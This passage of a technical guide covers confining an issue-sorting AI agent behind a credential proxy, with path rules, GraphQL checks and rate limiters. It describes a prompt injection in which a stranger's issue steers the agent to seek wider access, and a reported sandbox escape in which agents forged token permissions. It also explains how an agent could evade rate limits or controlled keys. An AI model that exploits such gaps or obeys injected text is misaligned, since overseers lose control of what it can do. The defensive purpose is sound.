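These patterns are slightly looser than the rule table because an asterisk in OpenShell's path rules matches any run of characters, including slashes. The second rule therefore also covers `/issues/1347/comments`, so the agent can read an issue's comments as well as the issue itself. That is harmless here, but the same behaviour makes `/repos/*/issues` match every repository on GitHub. An operator used to other systems might expect the asterisk to stop at the next slash.

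The proxy blocks requests that break the rules only if the configuration includes the line `enforcement: enforce`. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the default is "audit", in which the proxy logs these requests but still forwards them. Audit mode helps an operator discover which requests a job needs, but it also lets harmful ones through, so trial runs should use a test repository and a credential that can access only that repository.

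The last two lines restrict the rules to one program, curl, a common tool for sending HTTP requests. OpenShell identifies the program that opened the connection, or one that launched it, and records a cryptographic hash of the program's file the first time it runs. If the file changes, the proxy refuses the connection. This restriction stops an unknown program that the agent has downloaded from using the GitHub rules, but it is much weaker when the listed program is general-purpose. The agent can give curl any arguments, and a rule that names the Python interpreter covers every script the agent writes.

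This policy omits the label list and the length limit because OpenShell's rules for ordinary HTTP APIs cover the method, path and query parameters but not the body. An operator can add "middleware", a separate program that inspects the body after the rules have admitted the request and before the proxy adds the credential. It can reject or replace the body. NVIDIA supplies one example, which masks text that looks like a certain kind of API key, and says that it may miss some.

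OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a simpler restriction for tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud. Internet access is off by default. A user who turns it on can choose which domains the agent may reach and can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Willison described this restriction in June 2025, soon after OpenAI introduced it, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* still documents it.

The version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer has a matching "limited" mode, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026). This mode disables SOCKS5, a general way of relaying connections, because the proxy can't look inside a SOCKS5 connection to see whether the agent is only reading. HTTPS poses the same problem, so limited mode blocks HTTPS connections unless the proxy intercepts them, according to *network proxy*, the README for that part of Codex. The README also describes rules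 that match the path, query and headers, so the local version can filter by more than method.

A method restriction takes one setting and suits an agent that only looks things up. It isn't specific enough for the issue-sorting job, which needs POST for only two paths on one repository. It also doesn't prevent data leaks, because a GET request can carry text to a server in its path or query string, so the list of allowed domains still has to be short.

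### Letting the agent propose its own rules

Writing rules by hand is tedious, and an operator will usually forget something. For example, suppose the proxy enforces the stricter rule table, and the agent asks on issue 1347 which version shows the bug. The reporter replies in a comment, but the proxy refuses the agent's request to read it because no rule covers GET on the comments path.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an OpenShell feature, off by default, that lets an agent request a rule change after the proxy blocks a request. When an operator enables it, the 403 response includes the host, program, method and path, along with the location of instructions for requesting a change. The agent submits a proposed rule to an address that exists only inside the sandbox, and a developer approves or rejects it from outside. If the developer approves, the proxy loads the rule without a restart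 and the agent can try the request again. If the developer rejects it, the agent receives the reason and may draft a narrower rule.

OpenShell can also draft rules without the agent. It groups refused requests by host, port and program, and proposes a rule based on the methods and paths it recorded. If it has recorded only refused connections, it proposes access to the whole host. For GitHub, that would defeat the purpose of path rules.

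Rules drafted from real refusals tend to fit the job, and an agent may well write a narrower rule than a hurried developer would. But the rules are meant to restrain the same agent that is asking for more access. Suppose a stranger's issue tells the agent to post a summary in the stranger's own repository, and the proxy refuses the request. The attack would end there if the agent had no advisor to help it propose new rules. With the advisor, the agent may propose a rule that allows the post and explain that related bug reports are filed in that repository. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on whether a developer notices.

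NVIDIA therefore treats the rule as what the developer approves and the agent's explanation as only supporting context. This is good advice, since the same explanation can accompany a safe rule or a dangerous one. "Needed to read replies to bug reports" fits a rule for GET on `/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347/comments`, but it fits GET on `/repos/octocat/**` equally well, which opens all the owner's private repositories. The approved rule also stays in force after the request that prompted it, until the operator removes the rule or destroys the sandbox. The maintainer's habit of starting a fresh sandbox for each task limits this, provided nobody copies the approved rule into the standing policy.

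OpenShell's developers have since tried to reduce the number of decisions that need a person. In a May 2026 code change, zredlined (2026) describes a formal prover, a program that works out what a proposed rule would add to the existing policy. Proposals that raise no new findings take effect in about a second, and the rest wait for a reviewer, who sees the findings.

A prover can establish that a rule allows access to a new host or a new way to write, but not whether the task requires it, such as whether sorting issues requires commenting in a stranger's repository. For an agent that reads text from strangers, it is safer to draft rules from trial runs on harmless issues and to accept rules proposed during real work only if they add read access within a repository the agent already uses.

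### GraphQL and other APIs with a single address

Path rules work on GitHub's ordinary API because each kind of action has its own path. GitHub also has a GraphQL interface, where every request goes to `/graphql` and, as at Railway, only the body distinguishes one action from another. A "query" reads data and a "mutation" changes it. The outermost names in the request, called root fields, select the functions to run. This mutation deletes a branch or tag:

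```graphql
mutation IssueNote {
  deleteRef(input: {refId: "..."}) { clientMutationId }
}
```

The example GitHub policy in an April 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gave an agent full write access to one repository but only let it create and edit issues in another. It also allowed POST to `/graphql`, presumably because GitHub's command-line tool uses GraphQL for many commands. The agent could therefore have sent mutations for any repository its credential covered, bypassing the path rules for individual repositories.

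The current guide has a separate kind of rule for GraphQL. The proxy parses the body and checks whether the request is a query or a mutation, what the operation is called, and which root fields it selects. Every root field has to match an allow rule, and one match with a deny rule blocks the whole request. The operation's name is the least useful of these checks because the client makes it up, so the name "IssueNote" in the example above doesn't show what the mutation does. One of NVIDIA's sample rules allows mutations whose name begins with "Issue" and whose root field is `createIssue`, and the root field condition provides the protection.

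NVIDIA also suggests starting rules for several services. Its rules for Railway allow queries and a few reviewed mutations, and deny `volumeDelete` and `projectDelete`. Such a rule could have stopped the deletion of PocketOS's database. MuleSoft, which sells API management software, documents a simpler setup in which anyone may send queries but only administrators may send mutations.

Parsing still leaves two gaps. First, some clients send a short hash that stands for a query stored on the server, and the proxy can't tell from the hash what the query does. OpenShell refuses these requests unless the operator has registered the hash in advance. Second, OpenShell checks the names of root fields but not the values passed to them. GitHub's `createIssue` takes the repository as an argument, so a rule that allows `createIssue` allows it in every repository the credential can reach.

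The issue-sorting agent avoids all this because the ordinary API covers its whole job. Its rules leave out `/graphql`, so the proxy refuses requests to that path. Some commands in GitHub's command-line tool therefore fail, and the agent has to use the ordinary paths instead.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has the same problem. It uses JSON-RPC, in which the request body names the function to call, and all calls can go to one path. OpenShell doesn't accept its read-only and read-write presets for such services, because the HTTP method doesn't indicate which function is being called. Its MCP rules instead match tools by name, for example to allow `list_issues` and deny `execute_code`. As with GraphQL, the rules don't check the arguments.

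A narrow tool is the best remedy when arguments matter. The operator could write a tool called `add_label` that takes an issue number and a label, runs outside the sandbox, and builds the request to GitHub itself. The tool's code fixes the repository's name, so the agent can't change it, and permitting the tool by name is enough. It is no longer enough if the tool accepts a repository or a path as an argument, because the agent could then choose the target.

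### Batches

Some APIs let a client put several operations into one request. If the proxy checks only the first operation, or only the path of the batch endpoint, the others go unchecked. OpenShell checks every operation in a GraphQL or JSON-RPC batch and refuses the entire batch if any operation breaks a rule. Forwarding only the permitted operations would be riskier, because the agent might rely on a result that never came, and a job could stop halfway.

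The body of a batch request to an ordinary HTTP API may contain a list of methods and paths. The proxy would have to unpack the list and run the full matching procedure, including the conversion to standard form, on each entry. Refusing the batch path is simpler. The agent can send its requests one at a time instead, which also lets the proxy count them.

A single operation can also affect many records without looking like a batch. NVIDIA advises denying `bulkOperationRunMutation` for the online-shop service Shopify and `deleteMany*` for Hygraph, which manages website content. The proxy has no general way to recognise such operations, so the operator has to find them in the service's documentation.

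### GET requests that write and POST requests that read

Services don't always follow the convention that GET requests only read data and other methods change it. When a program opens an emailed link to confirm an order or cancel a subscription, it sends a GET request, and that request alone often completes the action. human.tech's *Policies & Approval*, the guide to another credential proxy, describes a default that lets GET and HEAD requests through automatically and asks for approval of everything else. That is a reasonable starting point for a well-designed API, but it assumes that GET never changes anything. An operator who doesn't know the service well should list the GET paths the job needs, as the issue-sorting agent's rules do, and try them on a test account first.

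Some POST requests only read data, and a rule that misjudges them causes refusals instead of damage. When the version-control program Git downloads a repository over HTTPS, it sends a POST listing the data it wants to a path that ends in `git-upload-pack`. The path says "upload" because it describes the transfer from the server's side. A strict read-only preset blocks this request, so the agent can't copy the repository. NVIDIA's sample rules permit POST for that path. An operator should add the same path-specific exception rather than switch to a preset that allows POST everywhere. The path for sending changes to the server, which ends in `git-receive-pack`, then stays blocked.

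### Functions that fetch an address, and administrative paths

Some functions, such as webhooks and importing a file from a link, make the upstream API contact an address that the caller supplies. The proxy can check only the request that sets this up.

Refusing the path is the most reliable remedy, and the issue-sorting agent's rules refuse webhooks because no rule covers them. If a job needs such a function, the proxy can parse the body and check the address against a list of permitted ones, but a permitted address may redirect the service to a different one. OpenShell also blocks names that resolve to internal addresses, but only for connections its own proxy opens, not for those that GitHub or another service makes.

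The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's sandbox began with two flaws in the package service. GitLab reports that one flaw let the agents make the service fetch any address they chose. The other was that the service's path for exchanging an expiring access token for a new one didn't check the old token's signature. The token contained its own permissions, so an agent changed them from read-only to administrator, submitted the token, and received a valid administrator credential.

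GitLab therefore advises operators to block the paths that a build client never uses. Such a client only downloads files, so it has no reason to call the service's administrative functions, configuration paths or credential-renewal path. If the proxy allows only download paths, it refuses all three without the operator having to list them. This would have blocked access to the second flaw. It would have blocked access to the first only if that flaw lay outside the download paths, because an agent can also exploit a function it is allowed to use.

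The proxy should renew credentials itself and block the agent's renewal requests, even on services without known flaws. The proxy keeps the real credential out of the sandbox partly by searching responses for it. A renewal response contains a new credential that the proxy has not stored, so the search would miss it and the agent would receive a working credential.

### Narrower credentials at the upstream API

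An operator can also restrict the credential itself. For example, a fine-grained personal access token can be limited to the issues of one repository, and GitHub then enforces that limit. The table compares such a token with the proxy's rules from the rule table, considering each protection without the other.

| Request | Credential for Hello-World's issues only | Proxy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on an issue in another repository | Refused | Refused |
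| A mutation on another repository through `/graphql` | Refused | Refused, because `/graphql` has no rule |
| A path that the proxy and GitHub read differently | Refused if it leads outside the permission | May pass |
| Use of a stolen credential from another machine | Limited to Hello-World's issues | No effect |
| Closing issue 1347 or rewriting its title | Permitted | Refused |
| A label that is not on the list | Permitted | Refused |
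| A comment with unsuitable text | Permitted | Permitted, unless a check on the body recognises the text |

GitHub applies a credential's limits after it has interpreted the request, so they hold whether the agent uses GraphQL, a batch or an oddly spelled path. They don't depend on the proxy interpreting the request the same way GitHub does, and they remain if somebody bypasses the proxy or steals the credential. A narrow credential should therefore be the first control wherever the service offers one. NVIDIA similarly recommends read-only credentials for GitLab's GraphQL API where possible, before any rules on mutations.

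The service that issues a credential decides how narrow its permissions can be. GitHub's permission to write issues covers closing, retitling and commenting, and can't be restricted to a particular label or a maximum length. A proxy can make these distinctions, and it can apply different rules to each agent even when they share one credential. Its rules can also change at the next request without a new credential.

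Upstream limits can fail too. PocketOS misunderstood the limit on its credential, believing that it was only for managing web domains. The package service in OpenAI's test didn't enforce its limit and accepted permissions that an agent had written for itself. Rules at the proxy would not have depended on the operator's understanding of the credential or on the service's enforcement.

OpenShell adds a third check between the two. It ties each stored credential to the hosts, ports and paths where the proxy may use it, separately from the rules on what the agent may send. If an operator loosens the agent's rules by mistake, the proxy still won't add the credential to a request for any other host, port or path, and returns a 403 response with an error code specific to this check. NVIDIA tells operators not to widen the agent's rules in response to this error, and to allow the credential at a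 new destination only if that destination is meant to receive it.

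## How rate limiters count and refuse requests

Rule 3 lets the issue-sorting agent comment on any issue in Hello-World, but it doesn't limit the number of comments. To enforce a limit, the proxy needs a rate limiter, a component that keeps a record of what the agent has already sent. When a request arrives, the rate limiter updates the record and refuses the request if the agent has used up its allowance.

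### Fixed windows

The simplest limiter stores a count and the time when the current window began. Each request adds one to the count. Once the count reaches the limit, the limiter refuses everything until the window ends, then starts again from zero.

Permit's proxy works this way. By default, according to its *Security* page, an agent may send 600 requests to one host in each 60-second window. An agent could send 600 requests in the last second of one window and another 600 in the first second of the next, so 1,200 requests would pass within two seconds without exceeding the limit in either window.

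Starting the window at the agent's first request does little to prevent bursts. The agent can send one request to start the window, wait 59 seconds, send 599 more, and send another 600 a second later. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide for the Python rate-limiting library `limits`, suggests adding a second limit over a shorter period, such as two requests a second alongside ten a minute.

When a limiter counts requests over a long window, a short burst can lock a client out for days. Let's Encrypt, which issues free TLS certificates, used to count most requests over a week. Frank (2025), in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, reports that users could use up their weekly limit in moments by repeating one request, then had to wait out the rest of the week. An agent stuck in a loop could easily lock itself out the same way.

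### The sliding-window estimate

A limiter can avoid the boundary problem by storing the time of every request and counting those from the last 60 seconds. That is exact, but it takes a lot of memory when limits are high. Cloudflare chose an approximation, which Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes. The limiter stores two numbers, the counts for the previous window and the current one, and calculates:

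```
estimate = previous count × share of the previous window still covered + current count
```

In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A client sent 42 requests in the previous minute and has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds cover three quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

With Permit's numbers, this limiter would stop the second burst, because the estimate is still about 600 when the new window opens. But the formula assumes that the previous window's requests were evenly spread, so an agent that sends 600 requests at the end of one window can send nearly 600 more at the end of the next, just under a minute later. Cloudflare checked 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that the limiter had wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of the requests, though presumably few of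 those sources were timing their requests to exploit the formula.

### The token bucket and GCRA

A token bucket limiter stores the number of credits left and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the limiter adds the credits earned since that update, up to the bucket's capacity. If at least one credit is available, it deducts one and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

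The issue-sorting agent's comment limiter has a capacity of 10 credits and gains 20 an hour, or one every three minutes. The agent can therefore ask several reporters for details in quick succession, but it can't keep up that pace.

The Generic Cell Rate Algorithm (GCRA), which engineers first developed for telephone and data networks, enforces the same limit with a single stored time. That time is the theoretical arrival time (TAT), when the next request would be due if requests came at perfectly even intervals. The algorithm has two settings. T is the interval between evenly spaced requests, and τ (tau) is how far ahead of schedule a request may arrive. A request at time t follows this rule:

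```
if t ≥ TAT − τ:
    forward the request
    TAT = max(t, TAT) + T
else:
    refuse the request and leave TAT unchanged
```

For the comment limiter, T is 3 minutes and τ is 27 minutes, the time it takes to earn nine credits. Suppose the agent has been idle and tries to post eleven comments at 12:00.

| Comment | Time | Credits before | TAT before | TAT − τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
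| 1st | 12:00 | 10 | 12:00 | 11:33 | Forwarded |
| 2nd | 12:00 | 9 | 12:03 | 11:36 | Forwarded |
| 10th | 12:00 | 1 | 12:27 | 12:00 | Forwarded |
| 11th | 12:00 | 0 | 12:30 | 12:03 | Refused |
| 11th again | 12:03 | 1 | 12:30 | 12:03 | Forwarded |

The two methods agree on every line because each record can be calculated from the other. While TAT is in the future, the number of credits equals 10 − (TAT − t)/T. So at least one credit remains exactly when TAT − t is at most 9T (27 minutes), which is the condition GCRA tests.

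Tony Finch proves the general case on dotat.at (2026) by turning the code for one algorithm into the code for the other. His versions differ from the comment limiter only in that they also count refused requests against the limit. An agent that keeps retrying too fast would therefore never get another comment through. This penalizes a runaway loop, but also a clumsy program that has merely retried too soon. The version in *Token Bucket, GCRA, and Virtual Time*, like the comment limiter, does not count refused requests.

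GCRA needs very little storage. Let's Encrypt switched to it and stored one timestamp for each thing it counted. Frank reports that the number of timestamps rose from 12.6 million to over 30 million within a week without noticeably slowing the limiter.

A rate limiter can count some requests more heavily than others. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a limit that counts most GET requests as one point and most requests that write as five. A proxy can likewise deduct more credits for a more harmful action.

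### Limits on simultaneous requests

These algorithms count requests when they start, so limiting how many run at once requires a separate concurrency limit. The proxy adds one to a counter when it forwards a request and subtracts one when the response ends or the connection fails. If the counter is at its maximum, the proxy makes a new request wait or refuses it. A timeout must also trigger the subtraction, because a request that never finishes would otherwise stay in the count forever.

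GitHub allows 100 simultaneous requests. The issue-sorting agent handles one issue at a time and needs only one or two.

The network can also enforce cruder limits below the proxy. In the set-up simedw describes, firewall rules cap each run's new and simultaneous connections, and a separate setting caps its bandwidth. These limits work even on traffic the proxy can't read, but they don't replace a count of requests, because one connection can carry many requests.

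### What to count by

Every limiter needs a key, a value that determines which requests are counted together. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines the "too many requests" response, lets a server identify users in any way and count requests by resource, by server or across several servers, but each choice has a gap.

| Key | What it limits | What it misses |
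|---|---|---|
| Session | One task | The total over many tasks, since each new session gets a fresh allowance |
| Agent | One agent's work across all its tasks | Several agents that together do too much |
| Credential | Everything the proxy sends with one credential | Which agent is responsible, so one busy agent can use up the others' share |
| Host | Traffic to one server name | The same service under another name |
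| Registrable domain | Traffic to every host under a name such as example.co.uk | A service that uses several domains |
| Endpoint (a method and path pattern) | One kind of action | The same action through a different endpoint |

Permit's proxy limits each agent to 1,200 requests a minute to each registrable domain, in addition to its limit for each host. A registrable domain is the part of a hostname that somebody can register, so requests to new.blog.example.co.uk count towards the limit for example.co.uk. An agent therefore can't get a larger allowance by spreading requests over many subdomains. But GitHub also serves files from githubusercontent.com, and a counter for github.com would not include requests for those files.

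Keys work better in combination. The comment limiter counts requests by agent and rule 3 together, so a fresh sandbox doesn't refill the bucket, and the agent can read issues without using up its comment allowance. This requires the operator to record which agent each sandbox ID belongs to. The key must also use the rule's path pattern rather than the literal path. Otherwise, issues 1347 and 1348 would have separate buckets, and the agent could post ten comments on every issue in the repository.

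The agent must not be able to choose the key that the rate limiter uses to count its requests. Envoy can build a key from several properties of a request, including its headers. According to Envoy's *Rate limit*, if a header used in the key is missing, Envoy generates no key for that limit, so the limit doesn't count the request. An agent that controls the header could leave it out, or send a new value each time to start a new count. Using the sandbox ID as the key avoids both problems because the platform supplies it.

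### Counting before or after the policy check

The proxy can count a request before or after it checks the rules. Counting first protects the proxy, which can then refuse a flood of requests without parsing every body. It also limits probing, in which an agent tries many paths to find one that works. But refused requests then use up the agent's allowance. If a stranger posts an issue and uses it to persuade the agent to try ten forbidden requests, the agent may have no requests left for its real work.

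If the proxy counts a request only after checking that it is allowed, ten credits correspond to ten comments sent to GitHub. But the agent can then make any number of forbidden requests without using a credit.

Permit's proxy first looks for a matching workflow rule, then counts the request, and then runs its more detailed policy and approval checks. A flood of requests that match a rule therefore can't overwhelm those checks or send a person too many approval requests. The proxy doesn't count requests that match no rule, so this limit doesn't restrict probing.

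Using two limiters solves most of this. The issue-sorting agent's proxy applies a loose limit to every request from the sandbox. It applies the comment limiter only to comments that have passed rule 3, just before it adds the credential, so a comment over 2,000 characters doesn't use up a credit.

GitHub may still reject a comment after the proxy has deducted a credit for it. The proxy could restore the credit when GitHub returns a clear error such as 422. It shouldn't restore it after a timeout, because GitHub may have posted the comment before the connection failed.

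### Sharing a count between proxies

An operator with many agents may run several copies of the proxy. If four copies each keep their own 10-comment bucket, an agent whose requests reach all four can post 40 comments at once. Sending all of an agent's requests to one copy prevents this, unless that copy fails or restarts with a full bucket.

The usual alternative is a shared store. Envoy can query a central service about each request, and the project's sample service keeps its counts in Redis, a fast database. The store must check and update the record in one indivisible step, or two proxies could both use the last credit. With GCRA, the proxies also need a common time, and *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA* (2015) recommends using the store's clock.

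Checking with a central service delays every request. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* describes two ways to reduce the load on that service. Each proxy can first apply a coarse local token bucket, so that a large burst never reaches the central service. Or each proxy can receive a share of the total allowance and report its use periodically. Cloudflare updated its counters in the background, so that ordinary requests never waited for them. Some requests over the limit can then pass before the servers start blocking. A website under heavy attack can tolerate those extra requests, but a limit of ten comments justifies waiting a few milliseconds for an exact check.

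### When the counter store fails

If the proxy can't reach the store, it can't check whether the agent has any allowance left. It can fail open and forward the request, or fail closed and refuse it. Envoy's `failure_mode_deny` setting controls this choice. When it is on, Envoy returns a 500 error to the client, and when it is off, Envoy forwards the request and counts it in a statistic.

Permit's limiter fails open, so requests still go through if its store has a fault. Its documentation tells operators to treat rate limiting as "availability protection, not as a security boundary". Failing open is reasonable for a limiter meant mainly to keep services running, because a store fault would otherwise stop every agent at once. The upstream API usually has its own limits too.

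However, those limits are far too high to contain misuse. GitHub generally allows 80 requests a minute that create content, and 500 an hour, so if the comment limiter failed open, the agent could post hundreds of comments before GitHub refused any. The agent might even remove its own limit by sending enough requests to overload the store. Refusing requests also does less harm here than on a public website, because no customer is waiting to check out and an issue that gets its label an hour late is rarely a problem.

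An operator who relies on a limit to contain an agent should therefore make it fail closed, at least for requests that write, spend money or read sensitive data. The issue-sorting agent could keep reading Hello-World's issues during an outage, because rules 1 and 2 already confine it to those issues. A small local bucket in each proxy is a workable compromise for the agent's other requests. It would let a few comments through and then refuse more, although each copy of the proxy would allow that many.

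### Status 429 and Retry-After

A proxy that refuses a request for exceeding a limit normally returns status 429, "Too Many Requests". The response may include a Retry-After header that specifies how long to wait. For the eleventh comment, it could look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 180
RateLimit: "comments";r=0;t=180
```

With GCRA, the wait is TAT − τ − t, which is three minutes here. Frank describes returning TAT − t instead. An agent that followed that value would wait 30 minutes, until the bucket was full again, even though it could post one comment after three minutes.

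The last line uses a header proposed in a draft standard, *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026). The line shows that no requests remain for the next 180 seconds. A server can also send the header with successful responses, so a well-behaved program can slow down before it gets a refusal. The header also helps a hijacked agent stay just under the limit, though the agent could find the limit by trial and error.

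GitHub may answer a request over the limit with a 403 or a 429, and the proxy also returns 403 for a forbidden request. The proxy should explain its refusals in the response body so that the agent doesn't wait and retry a request that will never be allowed. GitHub asks clients to obey the Retry-After header if it is present, and warns that it may ban an integration that keeps sending requests while limited.

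### Retries that arrive together

Several agents can exhaust a shared limit even if each makes a moderate number of requests. GitHub gives the maintainer 5,000 requests an hour in total, across personal access tokens and any apps acting for the maintainer. Ten agents that each stay under 600 an hour could together exceed that, and their retries would then add more requests.

tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026) works through an example with 100 programs that send requests within the same fifth of a second and all get a 429. Each program waits one second, then two, then four, a scheme called exponential backoff. Because they all follow the same schedule, all 100 return together. If the service can accept 60, the remaining 40 fail at the same moment and stay synchronised for the next round.

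AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that backoff alone produces clusters of retries. The standard remedy is jitter, a random addition to each wait. Retry-After needs jitter too because, as Polli and colleagues point out, many clients may come back at the exact moment it specifies.

GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* recommends sending requests one at a time from a queue, with at least a second between those that write data. Separate agents can't easily form a queue themselves, but a proxy that sees all their requests can queue them as well as spread out the retries.

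### HiveMind

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built such a proxy for agents that share access to a language model's API. They were prompted by an incident on 15 April 2026, when they ran 11 coding agents at once with one API key and three failed, two from reset connections and one from a 502 error. Each of the three lost the work it had done over about 45,000 tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

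HiveMind limits the number of simultaneous requests. It raises the limit slightly while responses are fast, and halves it when they slow down or an error occurs. This follows the method TCP uses to avoid congestion. The proxy also reads the service's rate-limit headers and pauses agents when little of the allowance remains. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then sends one test request. Each agent also has a token budget. When the budget runs out, HiveMind saves the agent's state and stops the agent.

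When a request fails with a 429, a server error or a reset connection, HiveMind retries it without telling the agent. The wait before retry k is

```
d(k) = min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + random amount between 0 and d_base)
```

unless the service has sent a Retry-After header, which takes precedence. Retries go through the same queue as new requests, so they can't all arrive at once.

The researchers tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated API. An agent counted as failed if it couldn't finish all its requests.

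| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Errors added at random | Failed without HiveMind | Failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 (modelled on the incident) | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

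The researchers then switched off parts of the design in the 11-agent scenario. Without retries, 7 of the 11 agents failed. With only the limit on simultaneous requests, 9 failed, although they had expected that limit to be enough by itself. Removing the adjustable limit caused one agent to fail, and removing either of two other parts caused no failures.

Only the large differences are convincing. The complete system lost 18% of the agents in the main test of this scenario and none in the second test, so a difference of one or two agents could be chance. The comparison also favours HiveMind, because the simulated agents without it gave up at the first error, while many real programs retry automatically. The HiveMind paper argues that separate retries would collide, but it reports no configuration in which agents had their own retries with jitter. In tests with two real model servers on local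 hardware, HiveMind added a delay of under 3 milliseconds per request. Those servers queue requests internally, so no agents failed with or without HiveMind.

HiveMind's hidden retries suit calls to a language model, where a repeated request mostly wastes money. They are riskier for the issue-sorting agent because a connection can reset after GitHub has posted a comment, so an automatic retry could post it twice. The proxy can safely retry GET requests under rules 1 and 2. If the connection is lost while posting a comment, the proxy should report this to the agent, which can read the issue to check whether the comment is there.

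The proxy should also treat GitHub's limits differently from its own. Holding a request for a minute helps when GitHub is busy, but the comment limiter refuses comments that exceed the proxy's own limit. If the proxy held them instead, an agent that tried to post 100 comments would get 10 through at once and the other 90 over the next four and a half hours, perhaps long after the agent's session had ended.

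## How much harm a limit allows

The comment limiter refuses the eleventh comment in a burst, but the first ten could all be harmful. If an operator knows how many requests a limiter can forward and how much damage each one can do, multiplying the two gives the largest possible loss.

### The loss bound

Suppose a token bucket holds up to b credits and gains r credits an hour. At the start of any period of T hours it contains at most b credits, and it gains at most rT more before the period ends. Each forwarded request uses one credit, so the number of requests N can't exceed the total:

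```
N ≤ b + rT
```

Let h be the worst harm that one permitted request can do. Then:

```
loss ≤ h(b + rT)
```

The bound holds regardless of when the agent sends its requests or what caused them. But h must be the worst case, including harm that depends on earlier requests. For example, an agent could publish half of a password in one comment, which is harmless alone, and the other half in the next.

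The rules on methods, paths and bodies reduce h, while the rate limiter reduces the number of requests. Halving either one halves the bound.

The bound is useless when h is very large. A bucket that forwards any requests at all must hold at least one credit, so the bound can never fall below h. In the PocketOS case, h was the loss of the company's production data. The operator has to forbid requests that could do this much harm or require a person's approval for them. Rate limits are suitable only for actions whose misuse the operator could tolerate at least once.

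### Budgets for the issue-sorting agent

A budget is the number of requests, bytes or currency units an agent may use in a stated period. The issue-sorting agent has one token bucket for comments and another for reads. The table shows the most each bucket lets through if it starts full.

| | Comments | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10 | 60 |
| Refill per hour | 20 | 300 |
| Most requests in the first hour | 30 | 360 |
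| Most requests in eight hours | 170 | 2,460 |
| Most records in the first hour, at 30 a page | | 10,800 |
| Most records in eight hours, at 30 a page | | 73,800 |

The last two rows depend on the page size. GitHub returns 30 issues a page by default but up to 100 if the client sets the `per_page` parameter. Rule 1 lets the agent use the paging parameters, so it could request 100 issues a page and collect 36,000 in the first hour. The operator should set rule 1 to reject any `per_page` value above 30.

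If Hello-World is public, copying its issues does little harm because anyone can read them. The figure of 10,800 matters if the repository is private, or if an operator puts the same limiter in front of a customer database. An unwanted comment does some harm whether the repository is public or private, because GitHub emails it to people who follow the issue, and deleting the comment doesn't recall the emails.

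### Why GitHub's own limits are much higher

GitHub allows 5,000 requests an hour. At 100 records a page, those requests would return 500,000 records, about 46 times what the proxy permits in its first hour. Legitimate clients may use the larger page size too, as the sample script in GitHub's *About pagination* does when it fetches issues.

GitHub says it limits API requests to prevent abuse and denial-of-service attacks and to keep the API available to everyone. Such a limit has to be high enough for busy legitimate customers and low enough to protect the servers. Neither requirement depends on how much a customer would lose if an agent copied that customer's data.

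Some of GitHub's limits rise with the amount at stake. An app installed on an organisation with more than 20 repositories gets another 50 requests an hour for each repository, up to a total of 12,500. A larger organisation needs more requests for its work, but it also has more data to lose. GitHub can also change its secondary limits, which restrict bursts and heavy use, without notice, so an operator can't rely on them in a loss calculation. They are still useful protection if somebody bypasses the proxy.

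### Weighting requests by their effect

GitHub's point system is a good model for a proxy's limits. GitHub allows 900 points a minute on its ordinary API, enough for 180 writes at five points each, but a separate cap limits requests that create content to 80 a minute. According to GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*, this cap also counts content created through GraphQL and the website, so switching interfaces doesn't raise the limit.

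A proxy can set its weights by harm. Suppose a request of kind i costs wᵢ credits and does at most hᵢ of harm, and the agent sends nᵢ of them. The bucket ensures that the sum of wᵢnᵢ is at most b + rT, so:

```
loss = sum of hᵢnᵢ ≤ (largest value of hᵢ/wᵢ) × (b + rT)
```

The action with the most harm per credit determines the bound for the whole bucket. Suppose a wrong label takes one minute to fix and a wrong comment takes ten. If each action uses one credit, an agent with 30 credits could create 300 minutes of repair work by posting 30 wrong comments. If a comment uses ten credits and a label still uses one, the agent could create only 30 minutes of work, whether it posts three comments or applies 30 labels.

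Separate caps are still useful because these estimates are rough. If the operator underestimates the harm of a comment, a cap on comments keeps the agent from using its entire allowance to post them.

### Bytes, records, money and whole tasks

Thirty comments of 2,000 characters each hold 60,000 characters, enough for many private files. A character can take up to four bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, so the comments could carry up to 240,000 bytes. A limit of 20,000 bytes of comment text an hour would still allow 30 questions averaging over 600 bytes each.

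To enforce a budget for records, the proxy has to check responses, because one request may return a single record or a hundred. It can count the records before passing them to the agent, and withhold the response if they would exceed the budget.

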